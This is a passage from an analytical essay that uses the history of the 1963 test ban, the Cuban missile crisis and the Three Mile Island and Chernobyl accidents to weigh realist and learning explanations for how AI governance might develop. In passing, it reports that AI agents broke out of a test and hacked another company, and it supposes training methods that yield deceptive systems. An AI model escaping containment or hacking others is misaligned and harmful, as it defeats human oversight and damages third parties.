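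The agreements between the two leading states also fit the prediction. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The incident channel doesn't restrict either state, and generals on both sides presumably want to stay in charge anyway. At the same summit, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Just before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on advanced chips for China (BigGo Finance, *US,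 China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Those limits have real force, but they restrict a rival rather than the United States itself.

However, people who believe in gradual learning also expect easy steps to come first, so these agreements don't favor either view. The consistent American position is somewhat better evidence for the realists. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. A year later, after AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, he gave the same answer on global governance.

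### Where interests come from

That steadiness could also come from a belief about the technology, and the belief could be wrong. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the AI companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. If American officials thought that the next generation of systems would probably escape human control, they would no longer see an advantage in building one first. Most realists assume that states want above all to survive, so they should expect a government that believed this to behave differently, even if its power hadn't changed.

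States have also revised their interests when the balance of power had hardly changed. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had argued that the United States was helping to develop a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. In 1972 both countries signed a convention banning biological weapons.

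Realists correctly point out that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gave up very little by accepting a ban on biological weapons, and that the ban mostly restrained countries without nuclear weapons. The convention also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. But the United States had nuclear weapons throughout the two decades it kept developing biological ones. It would have benefited from a ban for years before anyone in the White House acted, so argument and evidence probably explain the timing better than power does.

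Rivals have also accepted limits that required bigger sacrifices. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s capped the number of missile launchers on each side, and ControlAI credits the talks with letting the superpowers check compliance by satellite and similar means instead of relying on inspectors. Realists can explain this without assuming that either side learned anything. Charles Glaser, himself a realist, argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that rivals should sometimes choose arms control out of self-interest, because an arms race can leave both less secure. This is a good reply, but it gives knowledge a larger role than Mearsheimer would, since someone has to work out that the race is dangerous and find a way to check the limits.

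The realists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), trace the Soviet retreat under Gorbachev to economic decline, which made the empire and the arms race too expensive and new ideas attractive. Decline explains why Moscow needed to cut costs, but it explains less well why Gorbachev chose large concessions over smaller cuts and more repression at home.

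The realists are probably right about what happens once both sides understand a danger and still want incompatible things, as in 1946. They are less convincing about how governments decide what they want. Their view also becomes impossible to refute if a state's acceptance of a rule counts as proof that the rule was in its interest.

### Telling changed beliefs from changed interests

Analysts can test this view by writing down, before the evidence arrives, who would gain from a rule. If a report on loss of control then led the United States, China and countries without frontier companies to accept the same burdensome limit, changed beliefs would be the likelier explanation. If each government instead cited the report to support what it already wanted, the likelier explanation would be interests.

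A change in which country leads in AI would be even more informative. China supports a strong UN role while American companies are ahead. If a Chinese company took the lead and Beijing still asked for the same oversight, that would suggest conviction. If the two governments instead exchanged positions, self-interest would seem the better explanation. Similarly, an American offer to open its own data centres to inspectors would be much stronger evidence of conviction while the United States was ahead than after it had fallen behind.

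A government's secret conduct is harder to observe than its public conduct, but also harder to fake. A government that really fears losing control of AI should restrict its own military and intelligence systems, even where no rival can see the restriction and reciprocate. Budgets, procurement rules and, eventually, archives might show whether it did.

If governments support rules because of what they believe about risk, reassuring evidence should also change their positions. Suppose governments ban a training method because tests suggest that it produces deceptive systems, and better tests later clear it. A government that supported the ban because of the first tests has a reason to lift it, while one that supported it because it hurt a competitor will look for another reason to keep it.

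## Did the Cuban missile crisis produce the test ban?

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they agreed on a direct line between their capitals and joined Britain in signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The two rivals had apparently learned from a near miss, as many people hope governments will do with AI.

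The treaty was close before the crisis began. On 8 October 1962, eight days before he learned of the missiles, President Kennedy told Nikita Khrushchev that they were "within striking distance" of a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). He hoped to finish it by 1 January 1963. The crisis therefore can't explain where the idea came from or why the Americans wanted it. At most it can explain why Khrushchev accepted a treaty in July 1963 that he had refused in September 1962.

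### Fallout and the first pause in testing

The demand for a test ban grew largely out of a test that went wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. It was as powerful as a thousand Hiroshima bombs, far more than its designers expected. Its fallout, or radioactive dust, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one crew member's death. A military study that May found that a bomb of this size would dangerously contaminate about 5,000 square miles.

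*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects 65 declassified American documents on what followed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. President Eisenhower was interested in a pause in testing, partly for appearances. He complained in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But officials who wanted better weapons opposed him, and little happened for four years.

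In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed with Khrushchev that scientists should first work out whether anyone could check compliance with a ban. The scientists met in Geneva that summer as the Conference of Experts and finished their report on 21 August. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. After a final round of tests, all three countries stopped, and political talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The pause lasted almost three years.

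Up to this point, events were close to what believers in gradual learning would predict. Scientists from rival countries agreed on a technical report, and governments acted on it within a day, but problems began when the evidence changed.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The experts studied four ways to detect a test. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris, and instruments can pick up pressure waves in the air, an electromagnetic pulse, or shaking in the ground. A test deep underground usually produces only shaking, which may look like an earthquake.

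An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every seismic station should be a push. In an earthquake, the two sides of a fault slide past each other, and some stations register a pull first. One clear pull is therefore good evidence of an earthquake. But when the event is small or far away, the first movement is too faint to pick out from the background vibration, and seismologists can't tell whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

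The experts concluded that about 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (a third of the Hiroshima bomb). They had good records of only one underground nuclear explosion, a small American test in 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more in the Hardtack II series, and the signals were weaker than the experts' figures implied. A bomb of a given size would therefore resemble a smaller earthquake than they had assumed. Earthquakes generally become about ten times more common with each step down in magnitude, so an error of half a step roughly triples the number of earthquakes that a test could be mistaken for.

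Eisenhower's science advisers made the new findings public on 5 January 1959. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the Soviets to see "a breach of faith", and they did refuse to reopen the experts' report. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity would hardly shake the surrounding rock. In theory this could make a 100-kiloton test look like one of half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton bomb would have needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres, but nobody could show that the idea was wrong. In July 1959 Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

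Part of the alarm arose because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists correctly disputed the figures, but the Air Force's work was so secret that American scientists took several years to find the error. By July 1962 a research programme called VELA had shown that fewer earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Americans had thought. An error in an AI company's safety tests could also go unnoticed for a long time if the tests are unpublished.

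The United States wanted to settle doubtful cases by sending inspectors to the site. It asked for about 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified events above a certain magnitude. If inspectors pick one event in five at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test. If there are five tests, the chance of visiting at least one of the sites rises to 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). American officials therefore thought that a modest number of visits could deter cheating without catching every test.

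Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies, and he had some reason to, since Eisenhower had said he wanted "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave another reason for opposing inspections: inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was.

| Date | What the United States and Britain wanted | What the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
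| July 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Some, with the number left open | None |

A ban that left out underground tests avoided the problem, because debris from a test in the air drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it without the testing country's permission. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested such a ban in January 1959, mainly because he wanted to go on testing underground. Eisenhower proposed a version to Khrushchev that April, but Khrushchev rejected it in favour of a complete ban.

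### From new tests to the Moscow treaty

The Soviet Union ended the pause in testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an atmospheric test ban without inspections, and Khrushchev refused. The United States resumed testing underground that month and in the atmosphere the following April. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, including the Soviet test of a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded.

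On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two draft treaties in Geneva. One would have banned all tests and required inspections, while the other covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both, but on 28 September Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, offered to sign the limited treaty if everyone also stopped testing underground for five years while they negotiated a full ban. Without that condition, he argued, the arms race would continue underground and the Soviet Union would have to go on testing in the atmosphere, "as we are doing now". Kennedy did not want to give the Senate a treaty that would lapse if the later talks failed. By early October the underground pause was the main point in dispute on the limited treaty, and the negotiators were due to meet again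 on 12 November.

Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba on 16 October and announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. On the 28th Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes messages from that day in which both leaders turned to disarmament. Kennedy wrote that "as we step back from danger" they might make real progress on it, and he named the test ban as a priority.

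A second attempt at a complete ban followed. On 19 December Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections a year. He thought he was accepting an American offer, because the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov had understood from the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, that two to four would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Talks in January 1963 failed over the number, although Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

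Six months after the crisis there was still no test ban agreement. On 15 April 1963, Kennedy and Macmillan admitted to Khrushchev that they had reached an impasse and offered to send senior envoys to Moscow (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Later that month, Kennedy told reporters he was not "overly sanguine", according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

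Then things moved quickly. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington and promised not to test in the atmosphere if others also refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 20 June the two governments signed the hotline agreement. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and he no longer insisted on a pause in them. The envoys arrived in mid-July and initialled the treaty on the 25th, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

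### Fear, a ready text, or changed interests

The crisis frightened both leaders. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev on 28 December 1962 that perhaps only those responsible for nuclear weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring" (Kennedy 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Weil (2011) treated each year of Khrushchev's foreign policy from 1955 to 1963 as a separate case. He compared learning with other explanations for that policy, including the nuclear balance, Soviet domestic politics and relations with China. He concluded that leaders are most likely to change their beliefs after a "formative event", in this case the missile crisis.

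However, the timing fits this explanation only loosely. The first Soviet concession after the crisis, two or three inspections, only renewed the Soviet offer of July 1960. It also seems to have depended on a misunderstanding about what the Americans would accept. Fear may have made Khrushchev more willing to compromise in general, but it did not make him accept the number of inspections needed for a complete ban.

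Years of talks explain much better why the treaty took only ten days to negotiate. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets accepted the Western draft of August 1962 except for a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions and the American wording on how a country could withdraw. The Americans gave up the first clause in return for a right of withdrawal, which they needed to win over the Senate. Without a draft, the envoys might not have finished before the politics changed again, since Kennedy died in November 1963 and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. But the draft had been available for almost a year, so it doesn't explain why Khrushchev decided to accept it.

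Part of this preparation was multilateral. From March 1962 the talks took place in a committee of eighteen nations. Eight of them were non-aligned and kept proposing compromises, such as a quota of inspections spread over several years. Resolutions in the UN General Assembly also made testing embarrassing. The nuclear powers still settled the treaty among themselves in Moscow and then invited all other countries to join.

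The strongest alternative to fear as an explanation for the treaty is that interests had changed. Khrushchev's relations with China were collapsing. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping began bitter talks in Moscow on 5 July, three days after the Berlin speech, and the talks were still going on when the Western envoys arrived. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China, which was about to test its own bomb. Lidia Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister's wife, said much the same to the American ambassador at a reception. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) treats arms control more generally as one of the ways the two superpowers contained challenges to their joint dominance.

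Neither side had to give up much. Khrushchev had refused a limited treaty while his atmospheric tests were under way, but that series ended in December 1962. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised him that summer that a test ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in compact warheads. American generals accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued. Both governments could also take credit for ending fallout, which the public hated.

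The interests explanation also has a problem with timing, because the quarrel with China was at least three years old by 1963 and fallout had been unpopular since 1954. Some of the new interests may also have come from the crisis. Chinese leaders mocked Khrushchev for sending the missiles to Cuba and then withdrawing them, which made the quarrel worse. So if the quarrel led to the treaty, the crisis was part of the cause.

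On balance, governments wanted a ban because of fallout, left out underground tests because they disagreed over inspections, and finished quickly because they had a prepared text. The crisis was probably one reason Khrushchev agreed, along with Soviet relations with China and the end of his test series. Nobody can yet say how much each contributed.

### 1963 without the crisis

Without the missiles, the treaty might have come sooner, though this is a matter of judgement. The negotiators would have met in November with one main dispute left on the limited treaty, and they might not have spent the winter arguing about inspections.

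It is more likely that, without the crisis, Berlin would have got in the way of a test ban. In his September letter Khrushchev wrote that he had put the German question "on ice" until after the American elections in November, and that he meant to return to it. The last confrontation over Berlin had helped to end the pause in testing. After Cuba, Khrushchev pressed the matter much less. Kennedy also had more political freedom at home after the crisis. Before October 1962 his opponents could have called a test ban weakness. In September 1963 the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

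Without the crisis, a limited treaty in 1963 was therefore probably somewhat less likely than not. A treaty by the end of the decade would have been much more likely than not, since both sides already had a text they could nearly accept and fallout from testing would have continued. The hotline would probably have come later as well. If these guesses are right, the crisis brought the treaty forward by perhaps a few years.

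### What the two governments did not learn

The treaty did not stop nuclear testing. It allows underground tests as long as no debris crosses the border, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before. The race continued underground, as Khrushchev had predicted in September 1962. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China never signed, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. A treaty against all tests followed only in 1996 and never entered into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

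The technical obstacle to a complete ban shrank soon after 1963. A once-secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) describes a July 1965 paper which found that three inspections a year, the number Khrushchev had offered, would now detect as much as seven would have in 1963. But the Soviet Union had withdrawn that offer once it had the limited treaty, and in April 1965 its delegate refused technical talks because, he said, the obstacles were political. The American military chiefs also objected, arguing that secret Soviet tests could still change the military balance and that a few inspections would not help because the United States wouldn't know where to look.

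The history of the test ban is evidence against the idea that better measurement leads to agreement. Measurement helped in 1958, when the governments wanted to pause testing and needed to know whether they could verify a pause. Measurement had improved by 1965, but neither government wanted a complete ban enough to act on the improvement. The limited treaty may have been part of the reason, since the fallout had largely stopped and the public had less to protest about.

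Some Soviet officials also took the crisis as a reason to build up their arsenal. Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union had fewer than a hundred missiles that could reach the United States in October 1962, and around 1,500 ten years later. Part of this expansion had been planned before the crisis, but as late as 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, wrote that the country's inferiority in the early 1960s had been unacceptable and must never return.

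Both leaders gave themselves a good deal of credit for the outcome. In their New Year greeting, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev and Brezhnev attributed the escape to the "sensible approach" of the two sides. That explains only part of it. On 27 October an American plane strayed over north-eastern Siberia. Kennedy explained the next day, in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), that it had been collecting air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. In his letter of 28 October, reproduced by UMBC, a university in Maryland, Khrushchev warned that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, but he also thanked Kennedy for his "sense of proportion".

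Also on 27 October, American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine whose captain, by some crew members' accounts, wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo until another officer talked him out of it. American officials planning an invasion of Cuba did not know that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons, and found out about thirty years later. People tend to see a lucky escape as evidence of good management, and secrecy made that easier here.

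Secrecy also distorted what people learned about bargaining. In his letter of 27 October, which Unredacted (2010) describes, Kennedy offered to end the blockade and promised not to invade Cuba, but he left out a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Most Americans therefore believed for years that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down, as did some of the officials who planned later wars.

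### From the test ban to the agreements of 1968 and 1972

The test ban did lead to other rules, though not directly. Kennedy wanted it largely to keep more countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. His arms-control officials doubted that a test ban alone would prevent this, but thought it would improve the chances of other measures. In December 1962 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had begun to sound out allies about an agreement not to transfer nuclear weapons, and the Office of the Historian traces the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to that initiative. The 1968 treaty also depended on China's first nuclear test in October 1964, which made the danger harder to dismiss, and on an American decision to drop plans for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the bomb.

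Nye found that the superpowers had learned more about some of his five nuclear issues than about others. Their agreements were similarly uneven.

| Issue | What the two governments came to accept | Rules or practices |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | A nuclear war would ruin both, though some officers still spoke of victory | Caution in crises, without a treaty |
| Control of weapons | An accident or a garbled message could start a war | Hotline (1963), locks on warheads, agreements on accidents (1971) and incidents at sea (1972) |
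| Proliferation | Both lose if more countries get the bomb | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
| Arms-race stability | Missile defences can speed up the race in offensive weapons | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a freeze on missile launchers (1972) |
| Force structure | Very little about which weapons each side should have | Limits on numbers more than on types |

Beliefs also changed unevenly within each government. Nye notes that in 1965 a Soviet general called it a dangerous illusion to think that nuclear war could still serve politics, while a lieutenant colonel warned that giving up on victory would lead to "moral disarmament". Some of what the two sides learned about force structure made things worse. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads each, although a Senate committee had urged a halt to testing them. The Soviet Union followed a few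 years later. Underground nuclear tests helped both countries make the warheads small enough to fit several on one missile.

Cuba's influence is clearest in the control of weapons, but some of that learning came earlier. Kennedy had ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the crisis. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose objections Doğan reviews, doubted that cooperation on weapons control was significant, because narrow, short-term self-interest could explain it.

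Weber (1990), in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons*, accepts that the test ban was probably part of the thaw after Cuba. He denies that the thaw explains the much broader cooperation of the early 1970s, which followed several fairly calm years. In his account, the main cause was that by the late 1960s each side had so many well-protected weapons that neither could hope to disarm the other. This gave them a shared interest in managing the international system. Both governments took time to see this, and they understood it differently.

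Weber calls the process interactive learning, meaning that each government revised its ideas partly in response to what the other said and did. The usual example is the exchange over missile defence on which Adler built his theory. But interactive learning can leave the two sides with different lessons. At the Moscow summit of 1972, American leaders thought the missile-defence treaty was the main achievement. Soviet leaders cared more about a declaration of basic principles, which they took as recognition that they were now equals. They also told their public that Soviet military strength had made the Americans more realistic. When the United States kept excluding the Soviets from Middle East diplomacy the next year, they felt cheated. Weber thinks the cooperation did not last because of these mismatched lessons, and he dates the deeper change in Soviet thinking about nuclear weapons and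 security to the Gorbachev years.

This makes the nuclear record a little less encouraging for AI than a list of treaties suggests. Washington and Beijing could agree on a channel for AI incidents that one regards as a safety measure and the other as a sign of equal status, and they would discover the difference only when one of them needed to use it.

### The three-part test and the missing records

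The hotline passes the three-part test most easily. Both leaders said the crisis had shown the danger of miscalculation, and eight months later they created the hotline as a new practice. The cause is unusually clear. On 28 October Kennedy had to reply to a radio broadcast of Khrushchev's message because the official text had not arrived. Diplomats had discussed a direct link before the crisis, but nobody had found it urgent. This was simple learning, since neither government changed its goals. The hotline lasted, and the two leaders' successors used it during the Middle East war of 1967.

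The test ban meets the criteria for beliefs and rules. Its preamble states a wish to end the radioactive contamination of the environment, and the treaty bound its members to stop the tests that caused most of it. Evidence about fallout came before the treaty, and the people who made the decisions knew about it, which supports fallout as a cause. Kennedy gave fallout as a reason for the limited treaty in his letter of 8 October. So this was institutional learning, but the treaty's text reflects what was learned from the Bravo test, and that learning took nine years. Supporters of the shock view can fairly claim Bravo as a shock, but their claim for Cuba is weaker because it rests on the timing of Khrushchev's decision.

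Soviet records could settle much of this. The most useful would be papers from spring 1963 showing why Khrushchev, before his Berlin speech, dropped his demand for a pause in underground testing. The available notes of Soviet leadership meetings are brief and patchy. Drafts of the speech, instructions to the foreign ministry and the military's assessment of the 1962 tests would reveal more. If these discuss the risk of another Cuba at length, the case that Soviet leaders learned from the crisis becomes much stronger. If they are mostly about China, or about generals who had finished their tests and no longer objected, then Soviet interests explain more. A paper from before October 1962 that already recommended giving up the pause would show that the crisis was not needed for that concession.

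Kuznetsov's report to Moscow on his talks with Dean would help explain Khrushchev's concession of December 1962. If Kuznetsov reported that the Americans would settle for two to four inspections, Khrushchev may have thought he was offering enough to get a deal. If he reported eight to ten, Khrushchev knew that he was offering too little, and his letter was a bargaining move. Burr and Montford found no American record of the conversation of 30 October, and the surviving accounts differ even on whether an interpreter was there. The Office of the Historian's *December 1962* lists a one-page memorandum on Khrushchev's acceptance of inspections, from a talk between Harriman and the Soviet ambassador on 28 December, but it records what the Soviets told the Americans, not what Kuznetsov told Moscow.

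## What reactor accidents taught, and what was known before them

The Bravo test led to a treaty nine years later. The civil nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 are three more cases to compare with it. After each accident, investigators found that engineers or scientists had already come across the weakness behind it. Some of the earlier evidence came from precursors, smaller failures that shared causes with the later accident.

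### Three Mile Island and a valve in Ohio

On 28 March 1979 the cooling system at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania malfunctioned. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. The operators trusted a gauge that seemed to show too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The plant released some radioactive gas, but too little to give local residents a detectable dose, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

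Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A valve stuck open, the gauge rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. But the plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, had investigated the incident.

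Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company drew the right lesson from Davis-Besse and warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The warning never reached them, and the President's Commission concluded that it could have prevented the accident if anyone had acted on it. The company had also not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants.

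Most of the response was American. The NRC paid more attention to severe accidents and human error and stationed permanent inspectors at every commercial plant. Operators began training on full simulators of their own control rooms. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

The IAEA also did more than its critics usually remember. In June 1979 its board added emergency assistance and the exchange of safety information to its programme. It began offering reviews by teams of foreign specialists in 1982 and opened an incident reporting system in 1983. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States wanted a treaty on emergency cooperation. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), governments thought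 a treaty would be useful but expected one to take a long time, so they chose to write guidelines first and perhaps turn them into a treaty later. The guidelines on assistance appeared in January 1984 and those on notification a year later.

### What Soviet engineers knew before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous features. Graphite in the core slowed neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going, and the cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons. If the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water.

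The other feature was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to stop the reaction. In most of them, a length of graphite hung below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod came down from the top, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and power there rose for a few seconds. A reactor with most of its rods withdrawn could therefore surge when operators tried to shut it down.

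Western engineers knew about the first problem. American designers had concluded from a 1950s accident at a small experimental reactor in Idaho that any rise in power should tend to correct itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* (August 1986) quoted a 1975 American textbook that called the opposite tendency "obviously not a desirable state of affairs".

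Soviet engineers had two warnings of their own. One came in 1975, with an accident at the first Leningrad reactor. New rules then required operators to shut an RBMK down if they had fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods in the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limit was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread, and didn't know the more important reason for it.

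The second warning came in late 1983 from Ignalina in Lithuania, where physicists starting up a new RBMK measured the effect of the control rods and found that lowering them could briefly add power. The designers told the other plants and planned to change the rods, but had not changed them by April 1986.

On 26 April 1986, during a test of the electrical supply, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor let the margin fall well below 15 rods. At 1:23:40 one of them pressed the shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms came on for a rapid rise in power. According to Nuclear Engineering International, specialists have disagreed about whether boiling water or the rods started the surge. In either case, the shutdown system failed when the operators needed it.

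The difference between Davis-Besse and Ignalina matters for AI. Babcock & Wilcox never warned its customers after Davis-Besse, so better reporting might have been enough. After Ignalina, the Soviet designers did send out a warning, but nobody changed the rods because no authority had the power to require it.

### How much of the fast treaties already existed

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radioactivity that had not come from their plant, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Within a month Gorbachev called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to draft two treaties.

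Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August 1986 and completed drafts of two treaties, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The notification treaty entered into force a month later and the assistance treaty in February 1987.

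The drafters could work this fast partly because much of the text already existed. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* recounts that the IAEA's board had circulated model agreements on assistance as early as 1967. The preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* notes the agency's work on the 1984 guidelines. The lawyer who introduced the IAEA's *Conventions on Nuclear Accidents* (1986) in a legal journal that year also pointed to both the 1984 and the 1985 guidelines. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) with its *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

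| | Guidelines, January 1985 | Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice for agreements between neighbours | Binds every state that joins |
| Which accidents | An actual or possible release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same words, applied to a list of facilities and activities |
| Distance | In practice, plants whose emergency planning zone crosses a border | Any distance |
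| What to report | The plant, the nature and time of the accident, the release, weather and water conditions, monitoring results, protective measures | The same, plus the cause and a forecast of how the release will behave |
| Who must hear | The neighbouring state | The IAEA and every state that may be affected |

The definition and the list of facts to report are largely the same in both texts. The distance changed most, and Chernobyl was the reason. An emergency planning zone usually covers a few tens of kilometres around a plant, so the practical rule in the guidelines would not have required the Soviet Union to notify Sweden.

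Soviet experts had also attended the May 1984 meeting that produced the guidelines, but their government still kept quiet two years later. Non-binding guidelines therefore did very little by themselves, at least when a government had something to hide.

Most of the treaties' content came from work done after Three Mile Island, and Chernobyl made governments willing to be bound by it, much as SARS did with the health regulations. Governments would probably have agreed on treaties even without the guidelines, since demand was overwhelming and the duties were light, but it might have taken a year or two. There is little reason to expect that they would have agreed on one in the 1980s without Chernobyl, because they had decided against a treaty in 1982 and had given up on an earlier attempt in the 1960s.

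Realists can add that governments gave up almost nothing by signing the treaties. They agreed to tell other countries about accidents those countries would detect anyway, and the convention lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which India criticised. The five nuclear powers declared that they would report those too. Governments also put off the harder argument about how safe reactors had to be.

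### The wrong explanation of Chernobyl

From 25 to 29 August 1986, Soviet specialists explained the accident to foreign colleagues in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the IAEA, then wrote a report for the agency's September meeting. INSAG mainly blamed the operators. It said they had broken a remarkable number of rules and that the reactor's features had made the consequences of their errors worse.

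INSAG revised this in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). It now gave the most weight to the reactor's physics and the design of its control rods, and it found that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rule in force at the time. The operators had run the reactor in a dangerous state, but its designers had not told them how dangerous it was. The panel also blamed the Soviet regulatory system, in which nobody had made the designers act on what they knew.

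The change was one of emphasis. The IAEA says INSAG stood by its general conclusions about the causes, and the Soviet delegation had already admitted in 1986 that design flaws made the accident worse. By 1989 an Austrian lawyer, Berthold Moser, had written that the disaster was in no way attributable to the staff alone, in an article later reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA. But the earlier emphasis had consequences, and in 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two of its senior engineers to ten years in labour camps.

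INSAG got the first version wrong mainly because it depended on what the Soviet government told it. The correction relied on Soviet studies from 1990 and 1991, when officials could criticise the designers more openly. An international panel with only the developer's account of an AI incident would be in much the same position as INSAG was at first.

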